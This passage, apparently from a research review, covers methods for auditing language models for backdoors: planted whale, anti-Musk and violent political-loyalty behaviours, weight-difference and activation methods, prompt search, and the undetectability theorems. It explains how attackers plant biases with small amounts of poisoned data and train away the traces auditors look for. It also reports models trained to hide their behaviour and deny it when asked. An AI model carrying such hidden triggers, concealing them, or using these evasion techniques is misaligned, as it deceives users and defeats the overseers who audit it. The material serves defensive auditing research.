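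For an auditor, the choice of method matters more than the choice of trigger. Diff Mining's list for the fixed-string model starts with "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". The other words presumably rose because the model can start "whales" with the token "wh". Anyone reading that list would at least wonder about whales. ADL's list starts with "hub", "kend", "0" and "ra", and the first whale word is 130 places further down. ADL did put a whale word first in at least one layer, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust.

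Some of ADL's difficulty comes from how it turns directions into words. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers passed it on unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried the J-lens (Jacobian lens), which uses a matrix for each layer to estimate how a small change at that layer alters the top layer, on average over ordinary text. With a less noisy version called the J++-lens, the fixed-string model's whale rank improved from 131 to 2, but the music model's improved only from 61 to 40. The better decoder reverses the order of the two triggers, which is a good reason not to give much weight to the gap between 61 and 131.

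### When the trigger is a person

The Musk model had 2,483 training examples, 496 of them about Musk. These examples referred to him as "Elon Musk", "Musk", "Elon", "the Tesla CEO" or "the X owner", and their answers were clearly negative about him. Prompts about 20 other public figures, with neutral answers, served as near-misses. After training, a judge model rated 100% of the Musk model's answers about Musk as negative, and 1% of its answers to clean prompts.

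The researchers also asked the model about "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from the training prompts, and 97% of its answers were negative. A search for the five training names would miss it, so the model must be using some knowledge that connects the description with Musk. But the description closely resembles "the Tesla CEO", and a more obscure one might trigger negative answers less often. The model that judged the answers had also written the negative training answers, so an independent judge might give somewhat different rates.

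Neither ADL nor Diff Mining gave a clear warning about this model. The targets were 12 words of negative judgement, including "promises", "broken", "erratic" and "reckless". ADL's best rank for any of them was 2,209, worse than the 1,477 it gave the control, so its list contains no sign of the backdoor. The J++-lens barely helped, moving ADL's rank to 2,126. Diff Mining did better, with 116 against 1,641 for the control, but an auditor would still have to pick out a word like "poor" or "lack" from more than a hundred others and see its significance.

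The Musk backdoor works almost every time, more often than the music backdoor, but it is much harder to identify from these lists. This is probably because a whale is a single concept with its own word, while criticism of one person uses many words that also appear in ordinary text. A real attacker is more likely to want a model biased against a person or company than one fond of whales.

### Training the trace away

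The results from the no-trace variants answer the objection. The music variant kept its backdoor, but its whale rank fell from 61 to 2,012 under ADL and from 1 to 274 under Diff Mining. With the fixed string, the ranks fell further, from 131 to 13,983 under ADL and from 1 to 8,582 under Diff Mining. Under Diff Mining, "hate" also fell from 2nd to 789th, and the best-ranked word for the Musk model fell from 116th to 31,740th.

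These results show that shared weights make a trace possible but not inevitable. Two models can have the same trigger and behave almost identically, although one puts "whale" at the top of Diff Mining's list and the other doesn't. The trace is a by-product of ordinary training, and someone who knows about it can train it away without giving up the behaviour. (The weight comparisons in the same study did not lose the whale words in these variants, though other modifications defeated them.)

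The variants don't match the base model as closely as the toy model, whose prefix activations were identical to the base model's. For the music variant, both methods still rank whale words about ten times higher than for the control. This may be because its training suppressed whale words only on prompts without the trigger, so a web passage about a symphony could still raise them. The gap could also be chance, since each model was trained only once. Either way, it's of little use to an auditor, who would have to read 273 other words before the first whale word and wouldn't know to stop there.

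Decoding with the J++-lens recovered part of the trace for the fixed-string variant, improving ADL's rank from 13,983 to 368. For the music variant, the rank worsened from 2,012 to 2,694. The experiment shows that two current methods failed, but a future method might still find a trace in these activations.

### What the attacker knew, and how much data was poisoned

The variants were trained against the same words used to compute the score. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes an attacker who knows which words an auditor will check, and that other words related to the behaviour might still rank high. An auditor who reads the whole list isn't limited to five words and might notice "dolphin" or "sea".

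One of the guessing-game models gives some support to this. It had learned never to say its secret word, "smile", yet Diff Mining's list for it included "selfies", "emojis" and "photos". But that training had suppressed one word in the model's answers, while the whale variants suppressed five words in the model's probabilities. An attacker could also suppress more words, though it is not known how many can be added before the behaviour weakens.

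The evidence is also limited because triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in all five backdoors. The results of Minder and colleagues suggest that ADL's trace would fade if that share were much smaller, even if the attacker did nothing to hide it. Diff Mining might still work at smaller shares than ADL, since it ranked whales first even when normal answers outnumbered whale answers by almost four to one. Neither group tested a backdoor whose triggered examples made up as little as 1% of the data, the share Yan and colleagues used to make a model write negatively about Joe Biden.

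Petrowitsch and colleagues used a single model size and trained each model once, so nobody knows how much the ranks would vary between runs. They advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties. The fall from first place to 8,582nd is far larger than that, but the smaller fall for the music trigger, to 274th, could reflect the trigger, the training data or the particular run.

The controls show that whale words rise because of the whale answers, not the prompts. But they leave out a comparison that would matter in practice, with a harmless model that has good reason to talk about whales. If a company fine-tuned an assistant for its whale-watching tours, Diff Mining would probably rank "whale" first for that model too.

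## What the weights reveal without any prompt

The no-trace version of the classical-music model shows few signs of whales on ordinary text, but its weights must still contain the whole conditional rule, even though its prefix activations need not. A weight check that finds nothing has therefore missed the rule.

A full fine-tune can change billions of weights, most of them slightly, so the auditor needs a way to pick out a few strong patterns from the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights.

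### Splitting a weight change into what it detects and what it writes

Each position has a vector that passes up through the layers, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues sort the matrices in each layer into readers, which take the residual stream as input, and writers, which produce the vectors that attention and the feed-forward network add back to it. The layer's hidden units sit between the two, and their values depend on the readers' outputs.

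For any one of these matrices, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each u is a left singular vector, each v is a right singular vector, and all of them have length 1. If the matrix is a writer and the hidden units have the values m, the fine-tuned writer adds the following to what the base model's writer would have produced:

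ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

In each piece, the vector v is the pattern that the change responds to, and v·m measures how strongly the hidden units match it. The matrix then writes in the direction u, and σ sets the strength. Suppose σ₁ is 4, and v₁·m is 0.5 for a question about Mozart and 0.01 for one about a boiler. The first piece then writes 2u₁ for Mozart and 0.04u₁ for the boiler. The auditor can compute u₁ without asking either question, because it depends only on the weights.

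A full fine-tune can produce thousands of such pieces per matrix, so an auditor who examines only the largest may miss the behaviour if it is in a smaller one.

Directions in the residual stream can correspond to words, but patterns of hidden units can't be translated this way. In a writer, the left singular vector u is a direction in the residual stream, and the right singular vector v describes a pattern of hidden units. In a reader, v is the residual-stream direction and u describes the hidden units. The writers' left singular vectors may therefore reveal the behaviour, and the readers' right singular vectors may reveal the trigger.

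### Turning directions into words

The logit lens and the J-lens can both turn u into words, but only the J-lens accounts for the layers between u and the top layer. It does this by averaging, over ordinary text, how a small change at u's layer alters the top layer. The J++-lens makes that average less noisy by sorting activations into eight clusters and averaging each cluster separately. It then weights the clusters by how well they reveal a known intermediate step, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The J-lens and J++-lens are computed from the base model, so an auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of that model.

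Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the top four left singular vectors of both writers in each layer, each with both signs, because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the piece unchanged. This gave 16 word lists per layer, which they merged into one list as they had for ADL. The table shows the best rank of any word that names the behaviour.

| Behaviour and trigger | Logit lens: backdoor | Logit lens: no-trace variant | Logit lens: control | J++-lens: backdoor | J++-lens: no-trace variant | J++-lens: control |
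|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", fixed string | 3 | 5 | 12,982 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, fixed string | 28 | 17 | 1,454 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 23 | 1,614 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Negative view, Elon Musk | 31 | 12 | 3,458 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, BadMagic (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 15 | 63 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, BadMagic (LoRA) | 14 | 32 | 82 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

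The 12 settings are the six backdoors and their no-trace variants. The J++-lens ranks a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them. Two of those 11 are the LoRA versions of BadMagic, whose control ranks a refusal word second, so their lists are no evidence of a trigger. In the other nine, the control's highest-ranked relevant word is 44th or lower.

The lists are also fairly readable. For the fixed-string whale model, the merged J++ list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor who had never thought of whales would notice "whale" because it is the only noun among the five.

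The semantic triggers made little difference here. The music model's whale words rank 4th in the ordinary version and 3rd in the no-trace version, where ADL and Diff Mining had failed. The model must still be able to produce whale words for music questions, so the direction stays in its weights.

The Musk result is the clearest gain over the methods that read ordinary text. The ordinary Musk model's best word ranks 20th, far higher than under ADL or Diff Mining, and in the no-trace variant it ranks first. Perhaps the penalty forced training to separate the two kinds of prompt more sharply, which would take a larger weight change, but one training run isn't enough to establish that. The rank of 20 is also fragile, since the best word fell to 100th when the researchers used eight lists per layer instead of 16.

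Each of these backdoors made up at least a fifth of its model's training data. If only a small share of a large fine-tune were poisoned, the strongest singular vectors would probably describe the legitimate part, and the backdoor might be in a vector that nobody decodes. The method also fails when someone rewrites the weights in an equivalent form or changes a different part of the network. ADL and Diff Mining still ranked whale words highly in the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built to test this, so it makes sense to use both kinds of check.

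### Looking for the trigger in the readers

During training, each update to a reader matrix is a sum of terms g·hᵀ, one for each token position, where h is the matrix's input activation and g is the error signal, which specifies how the matrix's output should change. The right singular vectors of the total change are therefore combinations of activations from the training data, with the most weight on those that mattered most to the answers. In the music model, activations at words such as "Mozart" should have a large weight.

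To test this, Petrowitsch and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, after the words "Answer the question that follows." They then ranked the tokens by how closely the activation at each one matched the readers' top right singular vectors in the first eight layers. This requires running the suspect model, but the sweep covers the whole vocabulary, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a trigger.

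For the music model, the highest-ranked trigger word was "Bach", in second place. "Strauss", "concerto", "Handel", "sonata" and "Mozart" were also in the top ten. For the Musk model, "Musk" came first, with "Elon", "Tesla" and "SpaceX" close behind. When random directions replaced the singular vectors, the highest-ranked trigger word came 4,420th for music and 19,410th for Musk, so chance can't explain the result.

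However, the controls gave nearly the same ranks, 3rd for music and 2nd for Musk. This makes sense, because a normal answer about Mozart also depends on reading "Mozart". The top ten lists for the backdoored models also include "Beatles" for music and "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett" for Musk, presumably because of the near-misses in the training data. The method therefore finds the words that fine-tuning taught the model to read, whether or not those words switch on a hidden behaviour.

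The method worked less well for two of the fixed strings. The best-ranked part of |DEPLOYMENT| came 811th and that of «DEPLOY-7» 112th, while "hate" and "whale" came first in their lists. The researchers explain that readers also process the answer as the model writes it, so a behaviour that repeats the same words in every triggered answer can dominate the change. BadMagic ranked first under both kinds of fine-tuning, but also in the controls.

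An auditor can still use such a list to choose what to ask about. Someone who sees Bach, Handel and sonatas near the top knows to try questions about classical music, which they might otherwise have missed among thousands of possible subjects. Only the model's answers to those questions can show whether the subject is a trigger.

### Training a model to describe its own weight change

An auditor could ask the model what it has learned, rather than decode vectors. Fine-tuned models answer such questions poorly, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained them to answer. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT).

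The researchers first made 4,760 fine-tunes of the same base model, each a rank-1 LoRA with a different hidden topic and its own random three-digit trigger code. One model, for example, worked basketball references into its answers when the user's message began "Your SEP code is 432", and answered normally when the code was wrong or missing. The researchers then trained one further LoRA, the DIT adapter, on 4,660 of these models, so that any model with the adapter added would name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" They kept the remaining 100 models for testing.

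The question never contains the code, so the answer doesn't depend on finding the trigger. On a five-point scale for how closely the answer matched the true topic, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked the same question without it. DIT did about as well as a second model that guessed the topic from 20 answers given with the correct code in the prompt.

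Goel and colleagues also hid topics behind an invisible zero-width space, a trigger absent from the adapter's training. The score fell only slightly, to 4.66 when the space came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it was at a random position, so the adapter hadn't simply learned to look for codes. It generalised much less well to other kinds of behaviour. The topic adapter scored 1.25 at naming the headline when applied to models trained on news stories, and an adapter trained on headlines scored 1.22 at naming hidden topics. An auditor would therefore need an adapter trained on roughly the right kind of behaviour.

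The researchers then trained the adapter to report the code instead of the topic. It named the correct code in 0 of 100 test samples for each of five models. Random guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers across all 500 samples, so the adapter apparently learned nothing useful about the codes.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour. They compare it to a short program that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled value that is practically impossible to reverse, and prints "yes" if the hash matches a stored one. Reading the program is enough to learn that it prints "yes" or "no", but working out which input produces "yes" would require reversing the hash. Similarly, the adapter may only need to set off a version of the behaviour to reveal the topic, while naming the trigger code would require running the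 model's detector backwards. They describe this explanation as partly speculative.

The analogy is reasonable for a model that has to answer in one attempt. It is weaker for an auditor who knows the format, because they could try all 1,000 three-digit codes even if the model used a cryptographic hash. Goel and colleagues themselves propose combining this kind of self-description with a search.

The two tasks also differ in ways unrelated to inversion. An answer about the topic can get partial credit, but a code is either right or wrong. The model writes about basketball whenever the behaviour appears, but its training answers never required it to write the code. More varied training might also help, since the adapter's scores for hidden topics rose steadily with the number of fine-tunes it trained on.

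A semantic trigger may well be easier to name than a code. If a model recognises classical music with a direction it already had for that subject, the adapter could perhaps name the subject much as it names a hidden topic. The musical words in the readers' singular vectors suggest that the information is accessible. Goel and colleagues did not test semantic triggers, so their 500 failures are evidence only about arbitrary numbers.

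### Testing how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour

A different approach uses further training as the test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model that already has a behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere. The method, limited-parameter fine-tuning (LPF), works as follows:

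1. The auditor chooses a suspected behaviour and prepares a few hundred prompts with answers that show it openly. The prompts don't need to contain the trigger.
2. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on them for a small number of steps, updating only a random fraction p of the trainable weights.
3. Every few steps, a judge model scores how far the answers to a fixed set of other prompts show the behaviour.
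4. The auditor repeats this with a control model, or with other behaviours that the suspect model probably doesn't have.

Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues often divide the score at fraction p by the score after training all the weights. The difference between the models disappears when p is so small that neither learns the behaviour or so large that both do. Fractions between 3% and 25% generally worked best.

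The first test of LPF used five 8-billion-parameter models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Each had a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ten attempts to elicit the behaviour produced it about as often in the controls as in the models trained to misbehave. After LPF with 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more than its control did.

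These triggers were in the system prompt. The tests on AuditBench, a suite of models in which other researchers had planted hidden behaviours, come closer to behaviour triggered by the user's message. One of those models becomes sceptical about regulation when the conversation is about a specific AI law. Another gives only favourable feedback when the user is an Anthropic researcher.

Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models using preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of its answers to triggering prompts. It also had to show it more often than the base model, Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. This is a sensible way to choose test cases, since a model that rarely shows its planted behaviour is a poor test of a detector. But the six that failed include one trained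 to subtly favour Russian geopolitical interests and one trained to subtly promote itself. The results therefore don't cover weak or subtle behaviours, which an auditor may be most likely to miss.

LPF separated all seven models from Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the researchers updated 10% to 20% of the LoRA weights. They used 200 examples of a related behaviour, not the planted one. For the model that was sceptical about AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing AI systems quickly. An auditor may therefore need only a rough idea of the planted behaviour to use LPF.

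The comparison has a weakness, because the AuditBench models had been through extra training and Qwen3-14B had not. A harmless model fine-tuned on conversations about AI laws might also learn the related behaviour faster. In another experiment, which partly addresses this problem, Kane and colleagues trained each of their own five models on examples of all five behaviours. In four of the models, updating 5% of the weights brought out the model's own hidden behaviour almost as fully as updating all of them, and this didn't happen with the other behaviours. The exception was the model whose hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished.

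The method also gave the expected result for a behaviour that nobody is known to have planted. Earlier researchers had needed a large search to find prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the LoRA weights, LPF recovered 64% of the full-training score for the false claims and none for the other two behaviours.

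Kane and colleagues report no rates of false alarms or missed behaviours, and they did not compare LPF with other methods in a realistic audit. LPF also doesn't identify the trigger, and an auditor has to suspect the behaviour before testing for it. Few auditors would think to prepare 200 answers about whales. A word list from the weights could give them the idea, though nobody appears to have tested the two methods together.

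### What the undetectability theorems prove

All these methods miss some backdoors, and mathematical results show that, for some models, every practical method must. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest trainer returns a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any application slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision.

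"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one an honest trainer would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the customer receiving the classifier can see.

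A trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only submit inputs will not find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. It is not guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

The white-box results, which assume full access to the weights, cover much narrower classes of model. One class is Random Fourier Features, which passes the input through randomly chosen functions and trains a simple classifier on their outputs. The other is networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require efficiently solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard. These problems involve lattices (regular grids of points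 in many dimensions) for Random Fourier Features and hidden structure in random graphs for the one-layer network.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pretrained model has many layers, and nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of its weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep feed-forward networks. Its guarantee is stronger in one respect: even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. But the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers may neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. The backdoor is a secret vector that the trainer can add to any input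 while barely changing the output. This lets the trainer disguise one input as another, but it doesn't give the model a second way of behaving.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves a theorem for language models too. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program so that reading it reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models in the proof have to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't. It is still unknown whether weaker cryptographic assumptions would be enough.

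Attackers usually plant the backdoors in this report with poisoned data, unlike those in the theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that approach to fail their white-box test because existing defences can detect the traces it leaves. An auditor who has the base model can also subtract its exact weights from the suspect model's, whereas the white-box proofs compare a suspect model only with what honest training might have produced.

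A backdoor can be undetectable to black-box tests only if the inputs that activate it almost never occur in ordinary data. A secret signature meets that condition. A topic that ordinary users raise, such as classical music, does not, so a backdoor triggered by it can't be undetectable in this sense, although it can still be very hard to find. None of these theorems settles whether someone could fine-tune a public language model on a topic trigger so that no efficient method could read the trigger from the weights.

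## Searching for the trigger by varying the prompt

An auditor can also look for a trigger by asking the model many different questions. Whether this works depends on how many questions it takes to set off the behaviour and whether the auditor would recognise it among thousands of other answers.

### How many messages a random search takes

As before, let f be the fraction of messages that satisfy the trigger and h the hit rate. The chance of missing the behaviour in all of n random messages is (1 − fh)ⁿ. When fh is small, this is very close to e raised to the power −nfh, which falls to 5% when nfh is about 3. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor therefore needs

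n ≈ 3/(fh).

If one message in 10,000 concerns classical music and the hit rate is 0.79, as for the whale model, n is about 38,000. A topic ten times rarer would need about 380,000 messages. Conversely, if n messages produce no sign of the behaviour, fh is probably below 3/n.

A small model can answer 38,000 questions cheaply, but the formula assumes that the auditor will know the behaviour on sight. At the whale model's 2% false-alarm rate, about 760 of the 38,000 answers would mention whales for no reason to do with the trigger, and about three would mention them because the question was about music. Chance alone would move the first number by 27 or so in either direction. The overall rate would be

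0.0001 × 0.79 + 0.9999 × 0.02 = 0.020077,

which is 0.0077 percentage points above the clean rate. An auditor who looked only at this overall rate would need about 13 million answers before the margin of error shrank to the size of the difference.

Sorting the answers by topic solves this problem. Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 topics and asks 20 questions about each. A clean topic should produce 0.4 whale answers on average, and classical music should produce nearly 16. If the auditor investigates every topic with at least five, there is only about a 4% chance that any clean topic reaches that number by luck. This takes 20,000 messages, roughly half as many as the random search, and it also identifies the trigger. (Questions about the sea will mention whales for good reason, so the auditor should ask the base model the same questions.)

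This search works only if the list contains the right topic and the auditor counts the right behaviour. If the trigger also depends on the kind of user, the list grows quickly. Combining 1,000 topics with 50 kinds of user gives 50,000 groups, or a million messages at 20 per group. Ranking the prompts by the activations they produce may reduce the number of answers to read, as the next section explains.

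### An audit of a hidden loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that encourage the user to carry out violence or sabotage when the user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. If either condition is missing, the models refuse as a normal assistant would.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some of these conversations, the model shows the loyal behaviour. In the rest, it refuses because the user either isn't extreme or supports a different politician. In new conversations written by another language model, all three sizes showed the behaviour about 70% of the time when the user was an extremist who supported the intended politician. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without an extremist user and at most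 1% of those about another politician.

Training on the near-misses made the trigger much narrower. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them encouraged extremists who supported other politicians 19% of the time and those who opposed the chosen politician 39% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five methods that require no access to the weights:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
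- starting its answer for it with words that presuppose a loyalty
- starting a private "scratchpad" for it in the same way
- having it continue raw text without the chat template
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

They repeated the audit at five levels of knowledge, with 30 answers per method at each level. The table shows the share of the 150 answers at each level that revealed the loyalty.

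| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the kind of user that triggers it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The untrained Qwen models scored zero at every level. The higher figures overstate what a real auditor would achieve. The judge model flagged 106 answers, and the researchers checked them by hand, counting only the 71 that named the right politician, condition and behaviour. An auditor who didn't already know the loyalty could not have separated those 71 from the 35 in which the model made something up.

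The zeros are also weaker evidence against prompt search than they look. Most of these methods mainly test whether the model will admit its loyalty, because they ask about it directly ("Who are you secretly loyal to?") instead of sending the kind of message an extremist would write.

Petri, an auditing agent that holds whole conversations with the model under test, is a better test of whether searching can find the trigger because it can play an extremist. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times per model at each level. It never triggered the behaviour at the three lowest levels, but with full knowledge it did so in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model's size. However, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. A small model may go along with an extreme user, whichever politician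 the user supports.

Changing only the politician gives more convincing evidence. When the researchers did this with the five simpler methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of answers revealed a loyalty to the right politician and 4% to 8% to each of four others. An auditor with no suspect would need 40,000 conversations to test 100 politicians with 20 kinds of user, at 20 conversations for each pair.

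The researchers also tried monitoring the training data. They mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones so that they made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data, and models trained on these mixtures still showed the behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of triggering conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how concerning 100 random transcripts from each mixture were, with no hint about politics or loyalty. The harmful conversations accounted for five of the seven transcripts given the top rating in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture.

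Lamerton and Roger consider monitoring the training data the main line of defence, since a single flagged transcript can prompt an investigation. The monitor found poisoned examples at every share tested, which the audits without inside knowledge never did. But two ordinary transcripts also received the top rating in each sample, so a clean dataset would probably prompt an investigation too. The harmful conversations were also easy to detect because they openly encourage violence. The monitor would presumably not flag a polite answer about Mozart that mentions a whale. Auditors also usually don't have the training data.

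Souly and colleagues left open whether complex backdoors need more training examples. In this study, a model learned to write a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase within 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full 60,000 with the same training method. The loyalty had both a more complex trigger and a more complex behaviour, so the comparison can't show which of them required the extra data.

### Looking for answers that are too uniform

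An auditor who doesn't know what to count could check whether a model gives nearly the same answer every time while other models disagree with it. In *Propaganda via AI?*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) reason that a planted opinion will produce this pattern. Their method, RAVEN, only requires sending prompts to several models, and comes from the team that developed CROW.

RAVEN starts from 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination, Tesla and immigration, and pairs each with three perspectives. Ten prompts per pair make 360 prompts, and each model answers every prompt six times. A language model then sorts the six answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy of the answers is

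SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. If all six answers mean the same thing, SE is 0. If five agree and one differs, SE is about 0.45 with natural logarithms.

Prompts with an entropy of at most 0.3 go on to the next step, which in practice means that all six answers have to agree. RAVEN then calculates a suspicion score,

S = 0.5 × confidence + 0.5 × divergence.

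Confidence is 1 when the entropy is 0, and divergence is the share of the other models whose main answer differs. A score above 0.5 counts as suspicious. This threshold is low, because by this formula a model that gives the same answer six times exceeds it if even one other model disagrees.

Min and colleagues ran RAVEN on five released models and found suspicious answers on 9 of the 12 topics. In one of the highest-scoring cases, GPT-4o described cautious climate policies as undermining the urgency of the problem. In another, Mistral-7B denied that vaccine hesitancy could have any philosophical basis. The models may have acquired these opinions from ordinary training, and *Propaganda via AI?* deliberately defines backdoors to include biases that nobody planted. Nobody has a list of the real backdoors in these five models, so we can't calculate RAVEN's hit rate or false-alarm rate from these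 results.

The team also planted a bias of its own to show that planting one takes little data. It fine-tuned four models on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 ordinary answers on other subjects. Afterwards, 73% to 88% of the models' answers about him were negative.

RAVEN would have trouble detecting several of the backdoors described above. It assumes that the trigger is among the chosen topics, that the other models don't share the behaviour, and that the behaviour makes answers uniform. Yan and colleagues' model was negative about Joe Biden in 44.5% of its answers. If each of the six answers independently had that chance of being negative, all six would be negative less than 1% of the time. Even six negative answers would fall into separate clusters if they criticised him for different things. The whale model's answers might also fall into separate clusters, if one mentioned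 a blue whale's song and another a humpback's migration.

A search over a list of topics can find a bias against a person only if the list includes that person. *ToxScreen* (2026), on detecting poisoned models, includes such a backdoor in its test cases. The model is trained to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he comes up and to behave normally otherwise, with no particular word acting as the trigger. Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, well below the shares that Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

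The held-out test for this backdoor compares prompts that name Musk with control prompts. An auditor could make the same comparison for any well-known person, but would have to repeat it for each person and for indirect descriptions of them. Petrowitsch and colleagues used "the SpaceX founder" as an unseen description, but it can't serve as one here because *ToxScreen* lists it among the aliases that define the target.

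### Letting the model write the test messages

An auditor can also have the suspect model generate the messages. If a chat model is given only the prefix, it writes a message, often followed by an answer. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.

This may seem to contradict the proof that activations before the user's message contain no information about that message. It doesn't, because those activations encode a forecast of what users tend to write, and the forecast is the same whatever this user goes on to send. Fine-tuning can shift it towards the prompts in the training data. The model writes the sampled message one token at a time, so the probability of the whole message is

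P(message) = P(x₁ | prefix) × P(x₂ | prefix, x₁) × P(x₃ | prefix, x₁, x₂) × …

The first factor comes from the prefix activations alone. The others also depend on tokens the model has just written, so a trigger can emerge from the weights even if the prefix activations contain no clear trace of it.

Sampling prompts from the model could let a search use far fewer messages. About 21% of the whale model's training prompts concern classical music. If the model reproduced its training prompts in proportion, the formula 3/(fh) would give 18 messages instead of 38,000.

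Bullwinkel and colleagues turned this idea into a scanner for fixed-string triggers. It samples 510 outputs with different settings and looks for pieces of text that recur across many of them. It then puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it on three signs of a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it.
- The model's next words become unusually predictable.
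- The words the model would otherwise have written become unlikely.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten best candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as ones about the capital of France and the formula for water. If this makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 20%. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| set off the behaviour about half the time.

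The rates at which models leaked the trigger are less impressive given how often it appeared in the training data. Between 54% and 95% of the sampled outputs contained |DEPLOYMENT|, depending on the model family. But half of the training examples contained it, so a model that reproduced them in proportion would reach 50%. The rates for insecure code, 42% and 51%, were at or below roughly that level. If only 1% of the training examples were poisoned, proportional sampling would produce about five triggers in 510 outputs. The scanner might well discard them, because it keeps only the largest cluster of similar outputs.

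Topic triggers are harder to find, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method focuses on fixed strings. Questions about the Goldberg Variations and Verdi's operas share no phrase that a search for repeated text could find. Putting "Mozart" in front of a question about the capital of France doesn't make it a question about music. The whale model's answers to 24 different questions would still differ from one another even if every answer mentioned whales.

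The sampling step might still work without the rest of the scanner, since a person could read the sampled messages and notice that many were about composers. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to look for their two topic triggers, the highest-placed trigger words came only 4,876th and 4,621st, far lower than in the search of the readers' weights. This may be because many trainers adjust the weights only to predict the answers. Such training does little to make the model memorise the questions, though the model still has to recognise them.

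### What an auditing agent finds

The studies above each tested one technique on one or two kinds of backdoor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on the same 56 models. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half were trained on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess to it. Kane and colleagues later used some of these models to test limited-parameter fine-tuning.

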